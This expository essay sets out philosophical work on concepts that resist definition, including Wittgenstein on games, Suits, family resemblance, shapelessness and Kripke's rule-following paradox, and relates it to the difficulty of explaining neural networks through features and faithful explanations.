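# Concepts that resist formal explanation, and the limits of explaining AI systems

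## What it means to characterise a concept and to explain a model

Some concepts resist formal explanation. People use them correctly and agree on most cases, but nobody has produced a definition, a list of examples or a proof that captures what those people know. Philosophers have worked on this problem since Plato. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face the reverse problem. They have an exact description of the system, including the value of every parameter, but often cannot tell from it what the system is doing or why it works.

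### Extension and the ways to characterise a concept

The extension of a concept is the set of things to which it applies. The extension of "square" contains every square and nothing else. A function is a rule that assigns one output to each input, and its extension is the full table of inputs and outputs. The table for doubling pairs 3 with 6, 4 with 8, and so on without end. To characterise a concept is to give an account that determines its extension, which is usually attempted in one of three ways.

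The oldest way to characterise a concept uses necessary and sufficient conditions. A thing must meet a necessary condition to fall under the concept, and meeting a sufficient condition guarantees that it does. Having four sides is necessary for being a square but not sufficient. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* traces the approach to Socrates, who in Plato's *Euthyphro* asks what piety is and rejects a list of pious people or acts because he wants to know what makes them pious. The standard test of a definition is still his, which is to look for a counterexample, and the counterexample need only be possible. "A closed plane figure with four sides" is too broad a definition of a square because it includes every rectangle. Adding "red" to a correct definition makes it too narrow because it excludes blue squares. Even a concept this simple can be defined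 wrongly. The encyclopedia's short definition is a four-sided regular plane figure, where "regular" means that all sides have the same length, but a leaning rhombus also meets those conditions.

An input-output characterisation specifies only which output goes with which input. It can be a complete table for a small finite function, but for a function with infinitely many inputs it is in practice a sample of input-output pairs, or a test that accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones.

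A formal characterisation is an account in a language whose rules a machine can check, such as logic, mathematics or code. It may be a definition or a proof. For example, a program sorts lists of numbers if, for every list it receives, each item in the list it returns is no larger than the next, and the returned list has exactly the same items as the original. Without the second condition, which is easy to forget, a program that always returned an empty list would count as correct.

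These three ways overlap. The definition of sorting is an example of all three, because it gives necessary and sufficient conditions, it settles which outputs are right, and a machine can check it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* distinguishes specifications from models by what people correct when there is a mismatch. If a program departs from its specification, the programmer repairs the program, but if a model departs from the system it describes, the modeller repairs the model. A definition of an ordinary word and an explanation of an existing neural network are both models in this sense, so they have to change if they don't fit what they describe.

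Specifying a concept's extension does not fully characterise it, because different concepts can have the same extension. As far as anyone knows, every creature with a heart has kidneys and every creature with kidneys has a heart, yet having a heart is not the same concept as having kidneys. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the stronger example of three-angled and three-sided figures. These two concepts necessarily apply to the same things but still seem to differ in meaning.

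Characterising a concept is therefore different from explaining it. A characterisation is correct if it has no counterexamples, whoever reads it, whereas an explanation has to help a particular person understand and use the concept. That includes recognising cases that nobody listed and seeing what the concept is for. A person can understand a concept in some ways without being able to characterise it, or know a characterisation without understanding everything an explanation would teach. Small children can pick out squares without a definition, and someone who has memorised the two clauses about sorting can check whether a list is in order without having learned how to put one in order.

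### What a system does and how it does it

Suppose a teacher has four exam papers in the order Diaz, Brown, Chen, Adams and wants to alphabetise them. She can use insertion, placing each paper in turn among those already in order. Brown goes in front of Diaz, Chen between them, and Adams at the front. Or she can use merging. She splits the stack into two pairs, puts each pair in order (Brown, Diaz and Adams, Chen), and then repeatedly takes whichever of the two top papers comes first in the alphabet. Both methods produce Adams, Brown, Chen, Diaz, and they agree on every other stack too, so their input-output tables are identical.

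Insertion and merging take different amounts of work to sort the same papers. If 1,000 papers start in exactly reverse order and the teacher compares each new paper with the ordered ones from the back, insertion takes 499,500 comparisons. Merging takes fewer than 9,000 whatever the starting order. The input-output table doesn't record this difference because the difference is in the mechanism, the steps by which a system gets from input to output.

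Going from the steps back to the task can be just as hard. The programming text *What and how* prints a dozen or so lines of code, with no comments or mention of sorting, and then reveals that they are Quicksort, a well-known sorting method. It then discloses a planted error, a missing instruction to move a counter along, and says readers are even less likely to have spotted the error than to have recognised the method. In fact the printed code has a second fault. Its loop stops one item early, so even the repaired code turns the list 1, 2 into 2, 1.

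David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision in the 1970s, divided the understanding of information-processing systems into three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what steps lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical device. Marr used a supermarket cash register as an example. It adds because addition fits the way prices combine into a bill. It may add decimal digits from right to left with carrying, and it may do this with wheels or with transistors. The levels constrain one another only loosely. A child with a pencil can follow the cash register's algorithm, and a register with the same amount of wiring could follow a different one.

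However, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that no precise rule captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Blass's own way of sorting exams. He divides the stack into small stacks of about three to six papers, sorts each by insertion, and merges the results. The method becomes pure merging if each small stack holds one paper, and pure insertion if a single stack holds them all. Changing the stack size gradually turns one into the other through a series of methods, each so close to the next that a reasonable person would call them the same, and there is no clear point at which the algorithm changes. They add that the answer depends on purpose, since a difference in memory use may matter to someone programming a phone but not to someone with a large computer. A request for the mechanism is therefore incomplete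 unless it specifies how much detail is wanted and for what purpose.

### Neural networks, activations and features

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. It is made of layers of units called neurons, after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing anything negative with zero. With this rule, a neuron with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and 1 outputs 4. If the second weight is −1 instead, the sum is −2 and the neuron outputs 0. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from more or less random values and adjusting them in small steps until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible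 next fragment of text.

For any one input, each layer produces a list of numbers, one for each neuron, called the layer's activation. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that the text is in French or mentions a city. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), which surveys the uses of the word "feature", notes that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so neurons and features often do not match one to one. Researchers have applied "feature" to single neurons, to directions among the activations, to entries in a learned dictionary of such directions, and to parts of circuits, the small subnetworks behind a particular behaviour.

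A direction is a fixed pattern across all the neurons of a layer. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) gives the usual picture, in which an activation is a sum of such patterns, each multiplied by the strength of its feature in the input:

activation = (strength of feature 1 × direction 1) + (strength of feature 2 × direction 2) + …

To look for a feature, a researcher multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the products. In a layer of two neurons, with the direction (0.8, −0.6), the activation (5, 0) gives 4, so the feature is present. The activation (6, 8) gives 4.8 − 4.8 = 0, so the feature is absent. The first neuron is more active in the second case, so looking at it alone would wrongly suggest that the feature is still present.

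Researchers have not settled how far real networks fit this picture. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists it among hypotheses that nobody has rigorously proven. The most common tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a long dictionary of directions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) mentions a dictionary of about 34 million entries for the middle of a single model. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), such dictionaries do not break up a model's activity in a unique way, so the mechanism remains underdetermined, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible accounts equally well.

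Marr's levels help little until some of this work has succeeded. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that without an interpretation, we can only say that the representation is the lists of numbers and the algorithm is the whole calculation, a description that is true but useless. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the algorithmic and implementation levels overlap in neural networks, so an explanation may have to draw on both.

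### Explanations in words, faithful and plausible

A natural-language explanation describes in ordinary words what some part or state of a model represents or does. For a single feature, it is often just a label, such as "mentions of Texas". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), a critique of one recent method for putting internal states into words, describes the usual procedure. A person or another model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active, writes down what they have in common, and checks how well that label predicts the feature's activity on further text. Automated agents can now repeat this cycle. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents an agent that proposes rival explanations and tests them on prompts chosen to distinguish between them.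 The paper reports that this produces better explanations than a single attempt.

A label can pass such a test and still be wrong, because it may name something that only tends to occur with what the direction tracks. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* takes its title from such a feature, which activates on "coffin" as well as "coffee", two words that share their first four letters but are unrelated in meaning.

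*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) takes the terms "plausible" and "faithful" from earlier work and warns against conflating them. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and a second model, trained on explanations that people wrote, outputs "income too low for the amount". A loan officer would find that sensible. But nothing in the second model's training ties its explanation to what the first model computed, which may have depended on the applicant's postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that where explanations have legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome.

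Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness. It depends on the reader's knowledge and biases, as *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) observes, and researchers can study it by asking readers. Faithfulness cannot be measured as directly. Researchers can inspect every number in the model, but they disagree about which numbers amount to the reason for an answer. They therefore use indirect measures, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results can vary between tasks and models.

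The best available check on a feature's label is to change the inside of the model and see what happens. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2025 experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. When the model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a "Texas" feature becomes active before the model answers "Austin". The experimenters suppressed that feature and put in one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong, the swap would probably have failed. The evidence is limited because the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the original. But the experimenters saw the effect of the swap in the original model's answer, which is much stronger evidence than the label sounding plausible.

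### Five ways to resist formal explanation

"Resists formal explanation" can mean at least five things, and each of the eight cases that follow tests one or more of them.

- The instances share no feature. Socrates' question about piety assumes that all pious things have something in common that other things lack. For some concepts there may be no such thing to find.
- Examples do not fix the rule. The series 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if the rule is to double, and with 14 if the rule is to add 2, then 4, then 6. More terms rule out some candidates and leave others.
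- The outputs do not fix the mechanism. Insertion and merging put every stack of papers in the same order, and no inspection of finished stacks will show which one the teacher used.
- A correct formal statement does not bring understanding. A reader can follow each line of an uncommented sorting program and never notice that it sorts.
- There is no short statement, or no word. A feature may track a mixture of things that only a long list would describe accurately, or a single thing that people have never had occasion to name.

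## "Game" and "cruel": concepts whose instances share no stated feature

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that Socrates' assumption of a common feature was false for many ordinary words. He argued this using the word "game" in *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953.

### Games as a family

In section 65, Wittgenstein raises the objection that he has described many uses of language without saying what makes them all language. He replies that no single thing does, and that the uses are related to one another in many different ways. He then gives the same answer for games. He tells readers not to assume that games must have something in common because they share a name, but to "look and see whether there is anything common to them all", in the translation reprinted in History and Philosophy of the Language Sciences' *Family resemblance and semantics* (2015).

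Chess and football are competitive, but patience is a card game played alone. Many ball games end with a winner, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it does not win anything. Chess and tennis take different skills, and ring-a-ring-a-roses, in which children sing, circle and fall down, takes hardly any. It amuses the children, but chess may not amuse two finalists at a tournament.

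Each of these features is shared by some games and missing from others. Wittgenstein called such overlapping similarities "family resemblances", because build, eye colour, gait and temperament recur among relatives without any one of them appearing in every relative. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, gives a schema in which game 1 shares one feature with game 2, game 2 shares another with game 3, and game 3 shares yet another with game 4. Games 1 and 4 may then have nothing in common except that both are games.

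In sections 68 to 71 Wittgenstein adds that "game" has no sharp boundary. We can draw one for a special purpose, but we could already use the word without it. To teach the word, we describe some games and say that these and similar things are games. The teacher has no definition to withhold, so Wittgenstein does not regard the examples as a substitute for one. He imagines a parent who asks someone to show the children a game and finds him teaching them to gamble with dice. The parent can truthfully say that she did not mean that sort of game, although she had never thought of excluding dice.

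Whether a concept's instances share a feature is a separate question from whether the concept has a sharp boundary. Bald men all have little or no hair, but no exact number of hairs separates them from everyone else. An example from the philosopher Renford Bambrough shows that a concept can also have a sharp boundary when its instances share no common feature.

### Five objects and five features

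Bambrough presented "Universals and Family Resemblances" in May 1961. According to Webb's *Did Wittgenstein solve the problem of universals?*, he opened by claiming that Wittgenstein had solved the problem of universals, the old question of what the things that fall under one general word have in common. Bambrough imagines five objects, each with four of the five features A to E: ABCD, BCDE, CDEA, DEAB and EABC.

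Any two of these objects share three features, any three share two, and any four share one, but all five share none because each lacks a different feature. Yet a short rule covers them all. Having at least four of the five features is necessary and sufficient for an object to belong, and a machine could apply that test. Six of the 32 possible combinations of features pass, namely Bambrough's five and the combination with all five features. So a concept can have an exact formal characterisation even when no listed feature belongs to every instance.

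Wittgenstein anticipated this kind of reply. Someone might say that what all games have in common is the disjunction of their features, "this or that or the other". He thought this was only playing with words, like saying that what runs through the whole length of a thread is the continuous overlapping of its fibres.

His answer succeeds against a definition that only lists games. "Is chess, or is tennis, or is patience" covers three games but can't be used to decide whether something invented tomorrow is a game, whereas a rule requiring "at least four of the five" features can. Tsu draws the same distinction between a disjunction of games, which nobody would deny, and a disjunction of their features, which could be false. However, no one has produced the list of features for real games, or the number required. "Has a winner, or takes skill, or amuses people" would also include elections,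 surgery and jokes.

Games might also share a feature that nobody can find just by looking at them. The American philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum pointed out in 1965 that a family resemblance holds only between relatives, and that people are related by descent, which can't be seen in a photograph. Similarly, a woman laying out cards to tell a fortune may look just like a woman playing patience, though the two are trying to do different things.

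### Suits's definition of playing a game

Bernard Suits, a philosopher who taught in Canada, built his definition on what players are trying to do. He published it in *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978), a dialogue with Aesop's grasshopper as its hero. He defines playing a game by four conditions, with terms that he coined from the Latin for "game":

- The player tries to bring about some state of affairs, the prelusory goal, which one can describe without mentioning the game. In golf, it is that the ball is in the hole.
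- The player uses only the lusory means, which are the means that the rules permit.
- The constitutive rules prohibit more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in.
- The player has the lusory attitude, which is to accept the rules just because they make the activity possible.

In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, Suits distinguishes winning, which one can describe only in terms of the particular game, from the prelusory goal, which exists independently of the game.

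Suits also offered a short version, "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". According to Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, most writers in game studies who cite Suits use only this version. It is looser than the full definition, since it covers a pilgrim who walks to a shrine with dried peas in his shoes, voluntarily overcoming an unnecessary obstacle. But he accepts the obstacle as a penance, so he lacks the lusory attitude and is not playing a game.

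The full definition fits several of Wittgenstein's cases well. A patience player wants the cards in ordered piles and could sort them by hand in a minute, but she accepts the rules against doing so because without them there would be no patience to play. A child throwing a ball against a wall is playing a game if she is trying to keep the ball off the ground as long as possible, since she could do that better by holding it, but not if she is throwing it idly. The same movements can be a game in one case and not in the other, which would explain why looking at games did not reveal what they share.

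Other games are harder to fit to Suits's definition. Children playing ring-a-ring-a-roses follow a script in which everybody falls down at the end. They do not pursue any goal by inefficient means, so under the definition it is a dance with singing, although English speakers call it a game. A roulette player wants the ball to land on her number and may not put it there by hand, but once she has bet she is not allowed to influence where it lands, so it is doubtful that she is attempting anything. The goal of chess is checkmate, an attack on the king from which there is no legal escape, and the word "legal" seems to make the description of the goal depend on the game. A defender of Suits can answer that the rules for moving pieces define such positions whether or not anyone is playing, as they do for a person composing a chess puzzle.

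In Suits's definition, "just because" cannot mean "only because", since a professional footballer who plays for wages is still playing a game. Suits needs the weaker reading, on which she accepts the rules because they make football possible, whatever other reasons she has for playing. But the more reasons the definition allows, the more activities count as games. Huang and Ryall argue in *On the Relationship between Philosophy and Game-Playing* that most philosophy is a form of game-playing, with the lusory attitude as the deciding factor. Some readers will see this as a discovery about philosophy, and others will see it as a counterexample to Suits's definition.

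Whether ring-a-ring-a-roses refutes the definition depends on what the definition is for. If it is meant to describe how people use "game", it is wrong about this case and needs repair. But it may instead be an explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a vague concept with an exact one that serves the same purposes. An explication can exclude a few nursery games and still succeed if it explains what golf, patience and football have in common. Suits's definition does at least that, and anyone who says that games share nothing of interest now has to respond to it. Wittgenstein's point about competence still holds, because people used the word correctly for centuries before 1978 without Suits's definition.

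### Measuring family resemblance

Philosophers had argued about family resemblance using examples they chose themselves. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) ran six experiments on other people to test the hypothesis that the most typical members of a category share the most attributes with other members and the fewest with members of other categories.

The first experiment covered six categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles, with 20 items in each. Earlier participants had rated how good an example of its category each item was. New participants listed attributes of the items, for instance that a car has wheels. Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, and added up the weights of each item's attributes.

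The same calculation works on Bambrough's objects. Each feature occurs in four of the five objects, so its weight is 4. Every object scores 4 × 4 = 16, so all five are equally typical. If we add an object that has all five features, each weight rises to 5. The new object scores 25 and the others score 20, so it becomes the most typical member, although the rule admits all six equally.

In the experiment, the scores closely matched the ratings of typicality. The correlations for the six categories ranged from 0.84 to 0.94, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had only two. For fruit, the numbers were 16 and zero. In later experiments, Rosch and Mervis made up categories of letter strings so that they could control the overlap. People learned the strings with more overlap faster and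 judged them more typical, which suggests that overlap produces typicality.

These results are strong evidence about typicality, which is different from membership. A penguin is a poor example of a bird but is still fully a bird. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found in 1983 that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though they know the exact definition of "odd number". Graded ratings therefore cannot show that a concept lacks a definition. The attributes people list for a concept also leave out some of what they know about it. Few people asked about golf would write that golfers accept inefficient means for the sake of the activity, but people would notice at once if someone carried the ball to the hole.

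### Why an outsider might not learn "cruel"

It is harder to know where to begin a definition of cruelty than one of games, which could at least start with rules, goals and efficiency. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes three examples of cruelty from the philosopher Margaret Little: kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person, and forgetting to invite someone to a party. A doctor who performs a spinal tap may cause more pain than any of these without being cruel. Little thinks we cannot say what the cruel acts share without using the concept of cruelty.

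This matters to the dispute over non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements mainly express attitudes, such as approval, and do not describe moral facts. Words like "cruel" and "courageous" plainly describe something as well, so non-cognitivists divide each concept into a neutral description and an attitude towards whatever fits it. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* repeats Allan Gibbard's example of an imaginary people, the Kumi, who have the word "gopa". When they use it, they first observe that someone has killed an outsider in the face of danger, and then glory in the killing. A visitor who found the killing repellent could still learn to use the word correctly.

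John McDowell argued in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) that real moral concepts need not separate into a non-moral description and an attitude towards whatever fits it. If they always did, an outsider could learn which acts a community calls courageous without trying to understand why its members admire them, and McDowell saw no reason to expect that. He accepted supervenience, the principle that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some non-moral respect. But cruel acts, described without moral words, might still form no group that an outsider could recognise and extend to new cases. Philosophers call this idea shapelessness. An outsider might have to share, or at least understand, the outlook of people who use the word "cruel" to see why the acts belong together.

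Croom illustrates this with an attempt to define courage as strength and determination in the face of conflict. Someone who slaps every crying baby in a hospital room to get some quiet for reading meets that description but is not courageous. We could add that the act must not be foolish or degrading, but those words are themselves evaluative. The example shows that one short description fails, but it does not rule out a longer one that mentions, say, the babies' age and how little the person stood to gain.

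Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. McDowell set out only to remove a prejudice against it, and the strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone defend is that evaluative concepts may be shapeless for all we know. Väyrynen also doubts that the difficulty has much to do with morality. We may be equally unable to say what all painful experiences share without using the concept of pain, and "painful" is not an evaluative word. But some evaluative words may have a shape once the context is clear. For example, if the context settles that a person is selfish when she prefers some happiness for herself to ten units more for others, an outsider could identify selfish choices by arithmetic.

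### The argument that there must be a pattern

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the shapelessness thesis as part of a case against moral particularism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, perhaps the strongest defensible version of particularism is that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles, even if some principles are true. Jackson, Pettit and Smith took particularists to make the stronger claim that right acts have no descriptive pattern in common.

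The argument starts from how descriptions guide moral judgement. We learn that someone broke a promise, and we think the act was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and we think it was right, until we learn that it also cost many more lives and return to our first opinion. These changes are not arbitrary, and people who have learned moral words can make them in new cases.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument follows from this, and it applies to "game" as well. People learn a word from a finite number of examples. After enough of them, they can say whether the word applies to a new case or whether the case is unclear. This success would have no explanation if the examples had nothing in common beyond the word, so learners must be tracking some pattern, however complicated, and it may be a disjunctive one. They add that moral argument also presupposes a pattern. We ask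 people who defend abortion and oppose infanticide what difference they see between the two, and the question would be pointless if descriptive similarities did not constrain moral verdicts.

In reply, the particularist Jonathan Dancy accepts in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) that we may learn moral concepts from instances, but denies that recognising the similarities between them requires believing in principles. Tsu reports that Dancy appeals to Rosch's work. Learners may pick up the features of typical birds, such as robins, and judge penguins by comparison, which would explain why people take longer to identify a penguin as a bird than a robin. Tsu adds the logician John Horty's work on defaults, which are generalisations that hold unless something defeats them. Someone told that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, but withdraws the inference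 on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

Both proposals show that a learner can manage without a feature common to all the instances, but both still rely on a pattern. A similarity score with a cut-off is a rule for classifying new cases, and so is a ranked set of defaults. Each is more complicated than "has four equal sides", but a programmer could write either down. If people learn "cruel" in one of these ways, Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that there is a pattern to learn, and the particularist is right that it is not a principle of the form "all acts with feature F are cruel".

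McDowell's own answer, as Tsu develops it, is that our responses unite cruel acts. People who share interests, feelings and a sense of what matters respond to these acts alike, and that may be all that unites them. Tsu illustrates this with a Chinese story about filial piety, in which an elderly man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A foreigner could watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not understand why they are acts of filial piety. He would probably fail to recognise the next case, which might not involve dancing.

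The foreigner's failure shows that he has the wrong pattern or too few examples, not that there is no right pattern. If members of a community respond alike to new acts, something in the acts and something in the members together produce the response, and a description of both would include the pattern. McDowell can fairly reply that this is not a similarity between the acts themselves, since the description might have to include much of human psychology. Tsu adds that what counts as similar depends on the standard of comparison. A jeweller treats jade as one material, while a chemist distinguishes two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different compositions and structures.

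### Patterns too long to state

How people can learn these concepts still seems puzzling. Jay Garfield, whose objection Tsu also reports, argues that creatures like us could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear. If so, somebody should have stated it by now, but nobody has done so convincingly for "game" or "cruel".

Twenty features, each present or absent, allow 1,048,576 combinations. A concept defined on these features either applies or doesn't apply to each combination, so its complete table has more than a million entries. There are far more possible tables than short descriptions, so most tables have no description much shorter than themselves. Nobody could learn a concept with such a table from a few hundred examples, because the answers for the remaining combinations could be anything.

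Since people do learn "cruel" from examples, its pattern cannot be too irregular to learn. (Whether any number of examples can determine a rule is a separate problem, which arises even for addition.) But Garfield asks for too much. A learner has to be able to store the pattern in their brain, but doesn't have to be able to put it into words. We recognise a friend's face from an angle we have never seen before, and native speakers reject an ungrammatical sentence without being able to name the rule it breaks. So there can be concepts that people master but cannot state, and some researchers think the skills of language models are like this too.

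Väyrynen would not call such a concept shapeless. He takes the shapelessness thesis to be about whether anything unites the instances in principle, and a pattern too complex for language or thought would still unite them. The argument from learning gives good reason to believe that a pattern exists, but no reason to expect that it can be stated briefly. Someone might write out everything that makes an act cruel without using moral vocabulary, but the result could be so long that reading it would teach nobody to recognise cruelty.

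## Addition: why examples do not fix a rule

Addition has a short, exact rule, whereas nobody has found one for cruelty. Mathematicians can define addition in two lines, and children learn it from a few hundred sums. But the American philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that no fact about a person who has learned to add makes it true that she means addition by "plus". He took the argument from Wittgenstein's later work, but said he was presenting it as it had struck him, perhaps in terms Wittgenstein would have rejected.

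### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Everyone has some limit of this kind, and a small one keeps the example simple. She is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because in the past she used "plus" for a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

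Her past answers, such as 3 + 4 = 7 and 12 + 56 = 68, fit quus as well as they fit addition. Even if she had worked through all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, her answers would still fit both functions equally well.

The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but he questions what she meant by "plus". If she used the word for quus, then 5 is the answer that accords with her past use. He admits that this suggestion is wild, but if it is false, some fact must make it false. Kripke says that this fact must both determine that she meant plus rather than quus and show why she is justified in answering 125.

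The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that the sceptic grants her a perfect memory and complete knowledge of her past behaviour and her own mind. If she still cannot find the fact, she cannot have forgotten or overlooked it, so the sceptic concludes that it does not exist. He asks about the past only so that they can talk using words whose present meaning neither has yet questioned. If nothing settled what she meant in the past, the same is true of what she means now.

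The same reasoning applies to other words. By "green" she might have meant "grue", a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In one version, it applies to things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. It would follow that nobody means anything by any word. Kripke called this conclusion "insane and intolerable" and looked for a way to keep the argument while avoiding it.

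### A rule for applying the rule

She will probably reply that she learned a method and never generalised from old sums. To add 68 and 57, she counts out 68 marbles in one heap and 57 in another, pushes the heaps together and counts them all. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless someone made the heap by joining two others, one of which had 57 or more items. In that case the answer is 5. She can explain "count" by a further rule, but the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule too, so each rule she adds needs another to explain it.

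This regress comes from sections 185 to 202 of *Philosophical Investigations* (Wittgenstein, 1953). A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and thinks he is going on in the same way. The teacher says she meant him to write 1002 after 1000. But she also meant him to write 100036 after 100034, and she had not thought of either step when she gave the order. If she says she meant him to write the next but one number every time, she has only reworded the order, and they can still disagree about what the new words require after 1000. In section 198 Wittgenstein says that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets". Section 201 states the paradox that if every action can be made to accord with a rule, every action can also be made to conflict with it, so there is neither accord nor conflict.

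In the same section, Wittgenstein calls this a misunderstanding. He argues that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that we see it in what people call obeying the rule or going against it. A walker can follow a signpost without consulting a second rule about which end of the arrow matters, because other people trained her to go by signposts and there is a custom of using them. He concludes that following a rule is a practice.

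Many readers therefore think that Kripke mistook a step in Wittgenstein's argument for its conclusion. David Pears, in his London Review of Books review *Man as the Measure*, wrote that for Wittgenstein the paradox comes from mistakenly assuming that something in the mind must fix a word's use in every possible case. John McDowell similarly thinks that the paradox disappears once we stop assuming that understanding always requires interpretation. They may well be right about Wittgenstein, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) points out that Kripke's question remains. Even if nobody ever interprets anything, we can still ask what makes 125 correct and 5 incorrect.

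### Translating "gavagai"

The American philosopher W. V. Quine had raised a similar problem about translation in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is living among people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached rabbit part", or "rabbit stage", a short slice of a rabbit's life. Pointing does not help, because whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts and its current stage. The linguist could point at the ears and then at the tail and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But she first has to translate "same", and if she translates it as "belongs to the same rabbit as", the answer "yes" fits rabbit parts too.

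*Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* calls it strange that Kripke described the sceptical problem as perhaps the most radical and original in philosophy while also comparing it to the work of Quine, Goodman and Hume. However, Kripke's problem differs from Quine's in what counts as evidence. Quine admits only what an observer could learn from people's behaviour, so someone could reply that the speaker knows what she means. Kripke blocks that reply by letting the speaker cite anything about her mind as well.

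Plus and quus give different answers to 68 + 57, so that question separates them, although the sceptic can always propose another rule that departs from addition only at larger numbers. By contrast, "there is a rabbit" and "there is an undetached rabbit part" are true on exactly the same occasions, so no further sighting of a rabbit would separate them.

### Three replies to the sceptic

Perhaps the missing fact is a disposition, which is a fact about what a thing would do in certain circumstances. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and the woman would have said 125 last year if someone had asked her. On this view, she meant addition because she was disposed to give sums. This disposition rules out quus with its boundary at 57. But some numbers are too long for anyone to take in within a lifetime. Her dispositions therefore also fit a function that agrees with addition on every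 pair she could manage and gives 5 for the rest.

Simon Blackburn answered that a glass also has dispositions that reach beyond anything that will happen to it. It would break if someone struck it near Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there. Paul Boghossian replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that we can imagine the glass there without changing what it is, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such enormous numbers. With that brain she would also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, which doesn't show that she has the potential to beat him now.

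Mistakes are another difficulty. Smith never carries, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition but makes mistakes, yet if his dispositions settle what he means, he is computing some other function correctly. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that only clear-headed answers count, and that the share of answers other than the sum must shrink towards zero as the number of questions grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who meant a quus-like function and kept making mistakes could have exactly this disposition. Warren can fairly deny that such a person could exist. If she always gives sums when she is rested and sober, and never wants to correct them, it is hard to see in what sense she means quus. But it is unclear how Warren can count Smith as mistaken if Smith also forgets to carry when he is rested and sober. Kripke thought that most objections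 to dispositional accounts come down to the point that meaning concerns what a speaker should say rather than what she would say.

Another reply is that addition is simpler than quus, which needs an exception at 57. The American philosopher David Lewis developed this idea into a theory in 1983. He held that some properties are more natural than others, in that the things that have them really are alike, and that a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits its use. In his words, quadding is "worse by a disjunction" than adding, which goes on in the same way when the numbers get big.

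Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties, such as electric charge, and mathematical functions. Critics also object that the woman knows what she means without comparing hypotheses for simplicity. This second objection seems weaker insofar as people can know something directly without knowing what makes it true, as when someone knows she is thirsty without knowing any physiology. But Lewis still has to explain why the naturalness of a function, which has nothing to do with her, should determine what she ought to say. Simplicity is more convincing as a guide for an observer who has to guess which function she will follow next.

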